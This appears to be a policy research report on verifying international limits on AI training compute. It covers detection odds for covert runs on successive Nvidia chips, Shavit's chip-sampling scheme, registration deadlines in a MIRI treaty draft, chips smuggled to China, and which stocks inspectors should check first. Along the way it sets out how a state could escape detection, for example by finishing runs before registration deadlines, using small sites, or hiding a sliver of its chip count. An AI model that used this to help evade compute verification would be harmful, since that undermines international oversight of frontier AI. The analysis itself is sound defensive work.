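Halting chip improvements does little to keep a covert run from reaching a fixed capability, because better hardware accounts for only 22% to 36% of the yearly decline (on a logarithmic scale) in the smallest chip stock that suffices. Better algorithms account for the rest.

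Frontier training runs would keep growing for a while after a halt, as developers moved more of the existing chips into training. Nvidia's 2026 output equals 23 million H100s, or 2.6 million Rubins on paper. A single 90-day run on all of those chips would reach about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, 170 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is roughly three years of growth, though no developer could obtain every chip.

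If the agreement also bans large runs and its parties comply, the legal frontier stops at the limit. A cheat can then lead the world with just enough chips to exceed the limit, rather than hundreds of thousands. The fixed-threshold row therefore matters most to a verifier once an agreement is in force.

A cap on production is less effective than a halt. If it limits the number of chips, manufacturers have a strong incentive to make the fastest ones they can, and the smallest stock that suffices to reach a fixed threshold keeps shrinking. A cap in H100-equivalents would slow the frontier by limiting the world's total computing power, but a state could still do the same covert run with fewer, faster chips. To keep the fixed-threshold stock at 300, the parties would have to ban any chip faster than Rubin, however many chips they allowed.

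The date also affects how easily inspectors could detect missing chips. On paper, 300 Rubins are about 2,600 H100-equivalents, or 0.011% of Nvidia's output in 2026. By 2028 the same computing power would be less than 0.003% of a year's output, so inspectors reconciling factory records would have to be four times as accurate to notice the loss.

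## Shorter runs and the chance of detection in time

Faster chips also leave other states less time to find a covert run before it ends. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want warning signs that are reliable and appear before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that finding a run after the state has trained and copied the model gives other states information but no warning.

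### A constant chance of discovery

The simplest model assumes that a hidden project faces the same risk of discovery every day. If the rate is r per year, the chance that someone finds the project within T years is:

**P = 1 − e^(−rT)**

At r = 0.7, other states find about half of hidden projects within a year. That value is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate. The table applies it to a run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

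| Chip and format | Length of run (days) | Chance of discovery during the run |
|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 927 | 83% |
| H100, FP8 | 146 | 24% |
| B200, FP4 | 32 | 6% |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 8 | 1.5% |

For an even chance of detecting the Rubin run before it finishes, r would have to be about 32, which means finding a hidden project in under 12 days on average. The gap between the two chips narrows when the estimates use measured speeds and allow for failures. The run then takes 211 days on H100s, with a 33% chance of discovery, and 24 to 30 days on Rubins, with a chance of about 5%.

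Models of secret nuclear programmes rely on similar guesses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 50% chance of detection when the technologies that help a secret programme and those that help detect it are evenly matched.

### Preparation before the run

A state can reveal a covert project long before training starts, because it first has to get the chips and prepare a site. Wasil and colleagues list several signs that could appear at this stage. Customs records might show more AI chips entering a region than its declared sites need, banks might flag large hardware purchases, and insiders might report the project.

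If preparation takes a year and r stays at 0.7, the chance of discovery before the run ends rises to 92% for the A100s, 62% for the H100s, 53% for the B200s and 51% for the Rubins. Replacing H100s with Rubins shortens the run by about 95% but lowers the chance of discovery by only 11 percentage points.

The year of preparation is also an assumption. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, one of the largest ever planned, takes about two years and a few thousand construction workers. A site for 1,000 chips could be ready much sooner. A state might also have bought its chips and prepared the site before the agreement took effect, when this broke no rule and fewer people were looking for such activity.

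The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, makes a stricter assumption. Unless it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon. It defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Under the same rule for AI, a verifier would assume that preparations were complete and would have to find diverted chips within the length of the training run. This assumption is safer when a state's past purchases are unclear.

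### Site size and the rate of discovery

A state can lower r by using faster chips to shrink its site instead of shortening the run. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities also employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

Suppose r is 0.5 per year for each megawatt of site power. A site with 1,000 H100s, which draws about 1.4 MW, then still has a rate of 0.7 per year. The next table uses the middle of the earlier power estimates and includes a year of preparation.

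| Chip and format | Power with 1,000 chips (MW) | Chance of discovery | Chips for a 90-day run | Power (MW) | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 0.9 | 80% | 10,300 | 9.3 | over 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.4 | 62% | 1,625 | 2.4 | 78% |
| B200, FP4 | 2.3 | 71% | 357 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 3.4 | 82% | 92 | 0.3 | 18% |

In this model, a state that replaces 1,000 H100s with 1,000 Rubins becomes easier to find, because each Rubin needs more power and most of the risk of detection comes before the run. A state that keeps the 90-day schedule and buys fewer chips cuts that risk from 78% to 18%. With measured speeds and failures, the risk falls from 88% to about 50%. On these assumptions, using a smaller site helps a state avoid detection far more than shortening the run does.

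The assumption that the detection rate is proportional to power is crude. Satellites probably find few sites below 10 MW, so the real rate may fall faster than power does. But staff can also expose a project, and a project can't cut its staff in proportion to its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. If informants added 0.3 per year to the detection rate at any site, the chance of finding the 92-Rubin project would rise from 18% to 43%.

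### Shavit's sampling scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first quantitative treatment of this problem. It deals mainly with chips that inspectors know about. It proposes that each chip's built-in software record a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory at random times. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would then have to produce training records that explain each fingerprint. Inspecting a single chip from a banned run would be enough to expose the run.

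Suppose a state owns C chips that each perform a FLOP per day. A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) of them, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). If chips save f fingerprints per day on average, a chip used throughout an inspection period of M days has saved at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fM). To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must examine s chips in each period:

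**s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M / T**

Shavit uses a 90% chance of detection, 30-day periods and one fingerprint every ten days. The formula then reduces to roughly:

**inspections per day = 2.4 × a × C / H**

The number of inspections needed therefore grows with the number of chips and the speed of each chip, and falls as the banned run gets larger. The length of the run cancels out. If a state uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, inspectors are less likely to pick one of those chips in any given month but have ten times as many months to do it. Shavit calculates that stretching a run even a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Faster chips help a state that cheats, because the same run takes about 8,000 chip-days on Rubins, compared with 146,000 on H100s.

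In Shavit's main example, the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP takes 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector does 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If all ten million chips were Rubins running at their 4-bit peak, the same formula gives 2.7 million inspections and 2,700 inspectors. At a Rubin's estimated real speed, it would take 440 to 560 inspectors, which is still manageable.

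Another early estimate, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), assumed that a serious violation would occupy 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would then have a 90% chance of detection if they examined 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, even with 2.5 billion chips in the world. The assumption still roughly fits a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy 6,700 to 8,400 Rubin chips for a year after corrections for measured speed and failures. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy only 67 to 84, so inspectors would have to examine more than a hundred times as many chips as the paper estimated.

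The 90% target is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and that neither number came from a technical expert.

### Catching a run before it ends

Under Shavit's figures, inspectors could find the evidence as late as 30 days after a run has finished. Shavit assumes that a state will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. Late detection would deter such a state, but not one that wanted the model enough to accept being caught.

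The formula also guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, since a fingerprint taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit suggests catching runs earlier by setting the target at a fraction of the limit and inspecting continuously. Halving the target doubles the number of inspections.

The table gives a rough estimate of the work needed to catch a run in progress. In its scenario, a state secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run, and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding a fingerprint before the run ends. Any fingerprint from the run counts as evidence.

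| Chip and format | Length of run (days) | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 927 | 90 |
| H100, FP8 | 146 | 620 |
| B200, FP4 | 32 | 3,700 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 8 | 34,000 |

With Rubins, inspectors would have to examine a third of the stock every year. This is partly because a chip saves a fingerprint only every ten days on average, so most of the chips have none for much of an eight-day run. Saving fingerprints much more often would cut the number of inspections to about 10,500, but each save briefly halts the chip and may delay the others working with it.

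Sampling can also reveal that a state has moved declared chips to a secret site, because inspectors will ask for a chip that is no longer there. But it can't reveal chips the state never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a rational cheat chooses the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. A 90% chance of catching misuse of declared chips therefore adds little if a hidden stock has a 50% chance of escaping detection. Shavit relies on tracking chips from the factory to prevent hidden stocks.

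### Run lengths and the MIRI draft's deadlines

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to move all their larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

| Run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,000 chips | Days on paper | Shorter than 120 days | Shorter than 90 days | Shorter than 14 days |
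|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 927 | no | no | no |
| H100, FP8 | 146 | no | no | no |
| B200, FP4 | 32 | yes | yes | no |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |

The first 120 days are the weakest point. A state with 1,000 B200s or Rubins could finish a banned run before it had to register them, and then declare every chip honestly. Even if each run took the corrected 24 to 30 days on the Rubins, the state could finish four or five in that time.

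Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative that would start with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and move to those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would not catch the Rubins early, because 1,000 of them count as only about 8,800 H100-equivalents by highest TPP. Basing the stages on how quickly a cluster could reach the FLOP limit would cover the Rubin cluster sooner.

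The 90-day register has a similar weakness. If chips disappear just after an update, the run may end before the next update is due, and a cheating state could falsify that update anyway. Physical checks therefore have to happen more often than register updates. The draft provides for this at declared sites by giving inspectors ongoing access to the chips.

The notice period is longer than the shortest run, but this is less of a problem because the notice gives inspectors time to arrange to watch a legitimate transfer. A state that moves chips secretly won't give notice, so protection depends on detecting that the chips are missing.

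Other states also need time to act on what they find. Under the draft, the Executive Council has to approve challenge inspections, the on-site checks that parties can request when they suspect a violation. If approval, inspection and a response took 30 days in total, discovering the eight-day run on its first day would be too late to stop it. Other states would have to discover it during the preparation.

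### Larger models and repeated attempts

A violator might use faster chips to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner. Ordinary developers have done this, since their runs have grown longer even as chips have improved. Under the detection model, a violator has the same incentive, because most of the risk of discovery comes before training starts. After a year of preparation, extending the Rubin run from 8 days to 146 raises the chance of discovery from 51% to 62%, but makes the run almost 18 times as large in theory.

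So covert runs may not become shorter in practice, and inspectors might well find one while it is still going. But the Rubins would still pass the limit of 10^25 FLOP on about the eighth day, and the state could save a copy of the model then. The verifier therefore needs to find a run by the day it crosses the limit, whatever the state does afterwards.

The final run is also only part of a training project. Developers first test designs and software on smaller models, and large runs can fail, as Nvidia's 4-bit training of Nemotron 3 Ultra did twice before engineers recovered it. If this work takes three times as much computation as the final run, the whole project would take 584 days on 1,000 H100s and about 33 on 1,000 Rubins, the same ratio as for the final run alone. Faster chips would do much less to shorten the time people spend finding faults and deciding what to try next. If that time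 added six months to both projects, the chance of discovery, again with a year of preparation, would rise from 62% to 74% for the H100s and from 51% to 66% for the Rubins.

How much those six months help a verifier depends on what the agreement bans. If it limits only large runs, a state can do many of its experiments openly and hide only the final run. It can also start from published recipes and so need fewer experiments. The MIRI draft restricts research as well, so unapproved experiments with new training methods could themselves be violations, and inspectors would have more time to find the project before the final run begins.

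## Checking old stocks and new stocks

A verifier with few inspectors has to choose which chips to count first. The newest chips provide most of the world's computing power, and a cheater needs only a few racks of them. Older chips are much weaker, but many changed hands before any agreement required owners to keep records.

### Stock by generation

Epoch AI estimates each company's quarterly sales of accelerators from financial reports and analysts' figures. For Nvidia, the estimates from early 2022 to October 2025 add up as follows, with H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed:

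| Generation | Chips (million) | H100-equivalents (million) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 3% |
| H100, H200, H800 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 39% |
| H20 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 2% |
| B200, B300 | 2.54 | 6.41 | 56% |

The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules.

A100s and A800s are 11% of these chips but provide 3% of the computing power. The estimates leave out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, so the real number is higher, but even twice as many would provide less than 6%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the typical uncertainty at about a factor of 1.5 in either direction and doesn't subtract retired chips.

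Google's chips add 3.1 million H100-equivalents, Amazon's 1.9 million, AMD's 1.0 million and Huawei's 0.7 million. That brings the world total to about 18 million in October 2025.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, which is nominally larger than the earlier stock. However, that figure is based on TPP, while the estimates of the earlier stock use 8-bit speed. A mix of about 5.4 million B300s and 0.5 million Rubins would produce the 23 million, and the same chips come to about 18 million by 8-bit speed. By either measure, one year of Nvidia's output roughly matches everything the industry sold in the previous four. Google's chips added another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By the end of 2026, chips less than a year old will probably provide more than half of the world's capacity.

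### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world stock at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". We can't tell from the total alone whether they mean physical chips or H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents, both close to 20 million.

The 20.2 million total is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of it to China. That is close to the 1.09 million H100-equivalents in Huawei's output and the chips that Nvidia made for China, which together come to about 3.0 million chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

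Koopmanschap and Barten traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the company that owns them. The rest are the Chinese share and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Because the count is in H100-equivalents, that million could be 3.2 million A100s or 400,000 B200s. It would be enough for about 425 runs at once, using the corrected figure of 2,350 H100s for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

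Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore get records for most of the stock from five companies, but the remaining 29% would be harder to check.

### Chips smuggled to China

Smugglers have moved many chips out of the recorded supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (about 466,000 chips), which would be roughly a third of China's computing power.

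The researchers estimated the total in two ways. One estimate starts from 12 cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. They then assumed that the known cases represent about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%, and got a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

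The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, based on reporters' counts, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer and got a median of 700,000 chips. In the combined estimate, they gave more weight to the first method because indictments contain specific quantities.

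Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. It isn't clear where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

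The share of smuggling that is detected is even less certain. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is reasonably close to Epoch AI's. But it builds on a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security that also shaped Epoch AI's dealer model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

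Public records confirm that the trade exists but show only a tiny part of it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At Epoch AI's prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $37,000 for a B200, that amount would buy 360 to 540 chips. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

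The table converts Epoch AI's range into the number of 90-day training runs that the smuggled chips could support at once, at 2,350 H100-equivalents per 10^25 FLOP run.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Low estimate (290,000) | Median (660,000) | High estimate (1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 123 | 281 | 681 |
| 10^26 | 12 | 28 | 68 |
| 10^27 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

These are upper limits, because the chips are spread among many buyers and a state would have to gather them. But even on the low estimate, a state would need less than 1% of them for a single run of 10^25 FLOP.

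The Chinese government may still be able to find chips that evaded US export controls. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal within China. If China joined an agreement, it could order owners to register them. Other states would have trouble checking that register, because the sales records would lead to a front company in another country.

The smuggled chips are also fairly new. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of those smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and that B200s and B300s made up about half of the 2025 total. Most of the untraced computing power is therefore in chips from 2022 to 2025. These chips were made too early for an agreement to have tracked them from the factory, but they are powerful enough that a covert training run needs only a small site.

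### The case for checking new chips first

A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 300 Rubins or 10,300 A100s, and the Rubins fit in five racks. An inspector therefore accounts for as much training capacity by finding one Rubin as by finding 34 A100s.

New chips are also easier to count. At 72 chips per rack, half a million Rubins fill about 6,900 racks, and inspectors could realistically look inside every one. The same number of A100s, at eight chips per server, fill 62,500 servers.

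Records for new chips can start at the factory. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would track each chip from the production of its memory and logic dies until it is installed at a declared site, and would stop production wherever tracking isn't possible. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic dies and only three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. China's own supply chain is a partial exception.

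Few Rubin chips were probably in use when this argument became relevant. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. An agreement reached soon could therefore start with nearly complete delivery records for Rubin chips. Such records will be harder to assemble after two or three years of resale.

### The case for checking old chips first

If an agreement tracks new chips from the factory, the chips already in circulation are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can escape tracking, inspectors have to search for hidden older chips only once, when the agreement takes effect. Any chip they miss could stay hidden for as long as it works.

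The search also gets harder with time, because companies close, staff leave and owners resell their servers. Scher and colleagues would collect sales records for "the previous few years", which might miss the first A100s, sold in 2020. The parties would do better to ask for records going back to 2020 and to secure them before the agreement takes effect.

A100s are still in wide use, including at universities and other small organisations. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 research papers that mention the A100, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions don't measure how many chips are in use, but they suggest that many organisations besides the five largest companies own A100s.

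The case for starting with A100s is weaker because a site with 10,300 of them would draw nearly 10 MW, about enough for satellite analysts to find it. Scattered A100s are a problem mainly if somebody brings thousands of them together, which is easier to notice than the delivery of five racks.

### Security features by generation

Inspections could be easier if a remote verifier could confirm each chip's identity and location. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the chips then in use lacked the firmware, or built-in software, needed for this tracking. Modern accelerators have secure enclaves, protected areas that store cryptographic keys, and an update could use these for tracking. But owners could refuse the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security fixes that owners want. They expect this to work mainly on individuals.

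Newer generations of Nvidia chips offer more features on which to build checks. Nvidia introduced confidential computing as a standard product with the H100. This encrypts a chip's work and lets the chip sign a statement of which firmware it is running. The older A100 has no equivalent in general use. Nvidia extended the protection to the links between chips with the B200, and to the whole 72-chip rack with Rubin. For the B200's generation onward, it has also developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long signals take to reach known servers.

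These features protect a customer's data from outsiders, including the company that runs the data centre. A verifier would need them to work against the chip's owner, who can open the server and may have a state laboratory. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chip security would withstand a state. Citing earlier research, they estimate that developing mechanisms secure enough to do so would take two to five years, though less secure versions might be ready within months. They had seen no significant progress since that research came out in 2024.

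Requiring security features at manufacture is therefore mostly an option for chips that come after Rubin. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, physical checks, and measurements of power and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add secure features to existing chips in one to two years, provided the verifier already knows where the chips are.

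### How large a counting error can hide a run

Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips of one type. The table shows how many chips the state would have to leave out of the count to complete a 90-day run, and what share of the stock that is. The figures for A100s assume 40% utilisation, and those for Rubins use estimated real speeds and allow for failures.

| Size of run (FLOP) | A100s left out | Error in the count | Rubins left out | Error in the count |
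|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,030 | 0.2% | 30 | 0.006% |
| 10^25 | 10,300 | 2.1% | 300 | 0.06% |
| 10^26 | 103,000 | 21% | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| 10^27 | more than the stock | none large enough | 30,000 | 6% |

For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a count of A100s can be wrong by up to 2%, but a count of Rubins can be wrong by only about 0.06%. At Rubin's datasheet speed, 92 chips would be enough to reach the limit in 90 days, and the tolerable error falls to 0.02%. A state that could wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips of either type.

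Uncertainty about failures alone is much larger than that. The difference between annual failure rates of 3% and 9% is 30,000 chips, enough for about three runs with A100s or 100 with Rubins. Inspectors should therefore check every destruction certificate for Rubins, though a sample might be enough for A100s if reported failures were low.

Random checks can test a register without a full count. If 10,300 of 500,000 registered A100s are missing, checking about 110 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 300 of 500,000 Rubins are missing, the same chance takes about 3,800 checks. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 inspections per inspector each year, one inspector would finish the A100 checks in about six weeks and the Rubin checks in almost four years. Four inspectors would finish the Rubin checks in about a year.

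Clerical errors complicate this. If they made 0.1% of the Rubin entries wrong, 3,800 checks would turn up about four gaps even in a state that was complying, and inspectors would have to follow up each one.

### Ways to set priorities

The MIRI draft's cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents applies to every generation and treats old and new chips fairly evenly. Performing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes 3,250 H100-equivalents in A100s, 2,350 in H100s, or about 2,650 in Rubins by highest TPP. The cutoff determines what owners must declare, but not which declarations inspectors should check first.

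Tiers by generation would provide that guidance. Inspectors might account for every Rubin and B300, check H100s site by site, and only sample A100s. The danger is that a state combines small shortfalls from several tiers. To rule out a run, the missing chips of each type, divided by the number of that type a run needs, must add up to less than one:

**(missing A100s / 10,300) + (missing H100s / 2,350) + (missing Rubins / 300) < 1**

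If 5,000 A100s, 1,000 H100s and 50 Rubins are missing, the sum is 0.49 + 0.43 + 0.17 = 1.09, so the state has enough chips for a run, though no single type would be enough. In practice, a mixed cluster would be slower, because fast chips have to wait for slow ones. The tiers would need regular updates. Epoch AI found that a generation typically falls below half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after its introduction, and the H100's generation did so in about three.

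An appendix to the draft gives a fuller version of its staged option, which starts with the largest sites because they can reach a training limit soonest and are easiest to find. The times below are for H100s running in FP8 at 50% utilisation.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring starts by | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 10,000 | day 1 | under 1.2 | under 12 |
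| 1,000–10,000 | day 10 | 1.2–12 | 12–117 |
| 100–1,000 | day 100 | 12–117 | 117–1,169 |
| 16–100 | year 2 | 117–731 | 1,169–7,307 |

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, this timetable barely works. A site slightly below 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost 12 days to reach the limit and comes under monitoring by day 10. The two smaller groups are also too slow to reach the limit before their deadlines. Rubins using 4-bit arithmetic could do so in theory, but not at their estimated real speed. With the draft's own limit of 10^24 FLOP, the timetable fails for every group after the first, since a site slightly below 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish eight runs by day 100. The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters also conflicts with the draft's main text, which requires all of them to be registered within 120 days.

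Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright, or letting owners keep them in a monitored site with subsidised electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues expect such programmes to be most useful for clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, which are the hardest to find by other means.

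At Epoch AI's estimates of the original prices, buying back enough chips to prevent one 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $124 million for A100s, $59 million for H100s and $23 million for B300s. A100s would be as good a buy as H100s at about $5,700 each, roughly half their original price. A buyback would do little about smuggled chips unless it paid much more, because those chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It also relies on owners coming forward, so it would reduce the number of loose chips that a state could collect but would not reveal a stock that the state already had.

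### An order of priority

For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors should start with every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever its chips, because any single site that could reach the limit in 90 days is larger than that. Within those sites, they should count all the Rubins and B300s, where a small error matters most, and sample the older chips, so that few inspectors are needed for A100s.

Investigators who trace sales need a different list, starting with the H100s and B200s that passed through dealers and small cloud companies, since these probably make up most of the smuggled computing power. The Megaspeed case suggests comparing a company's imports with the equipment at its sites and starting with the largest gaps. Small clusters of A100s can come last, with a buyback to encourage owners to hand them over.

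A different limit would change this order. At 10^24 FLOP, about 1,000 A100s could finish a run in 90 days, so inspectors would have to look for old chips at much smaller sites. At 10^27 FLOP, they could almost ignore A100s, because a 90-day run would need about as many of them as Nvidia has sold since the start of 2022.
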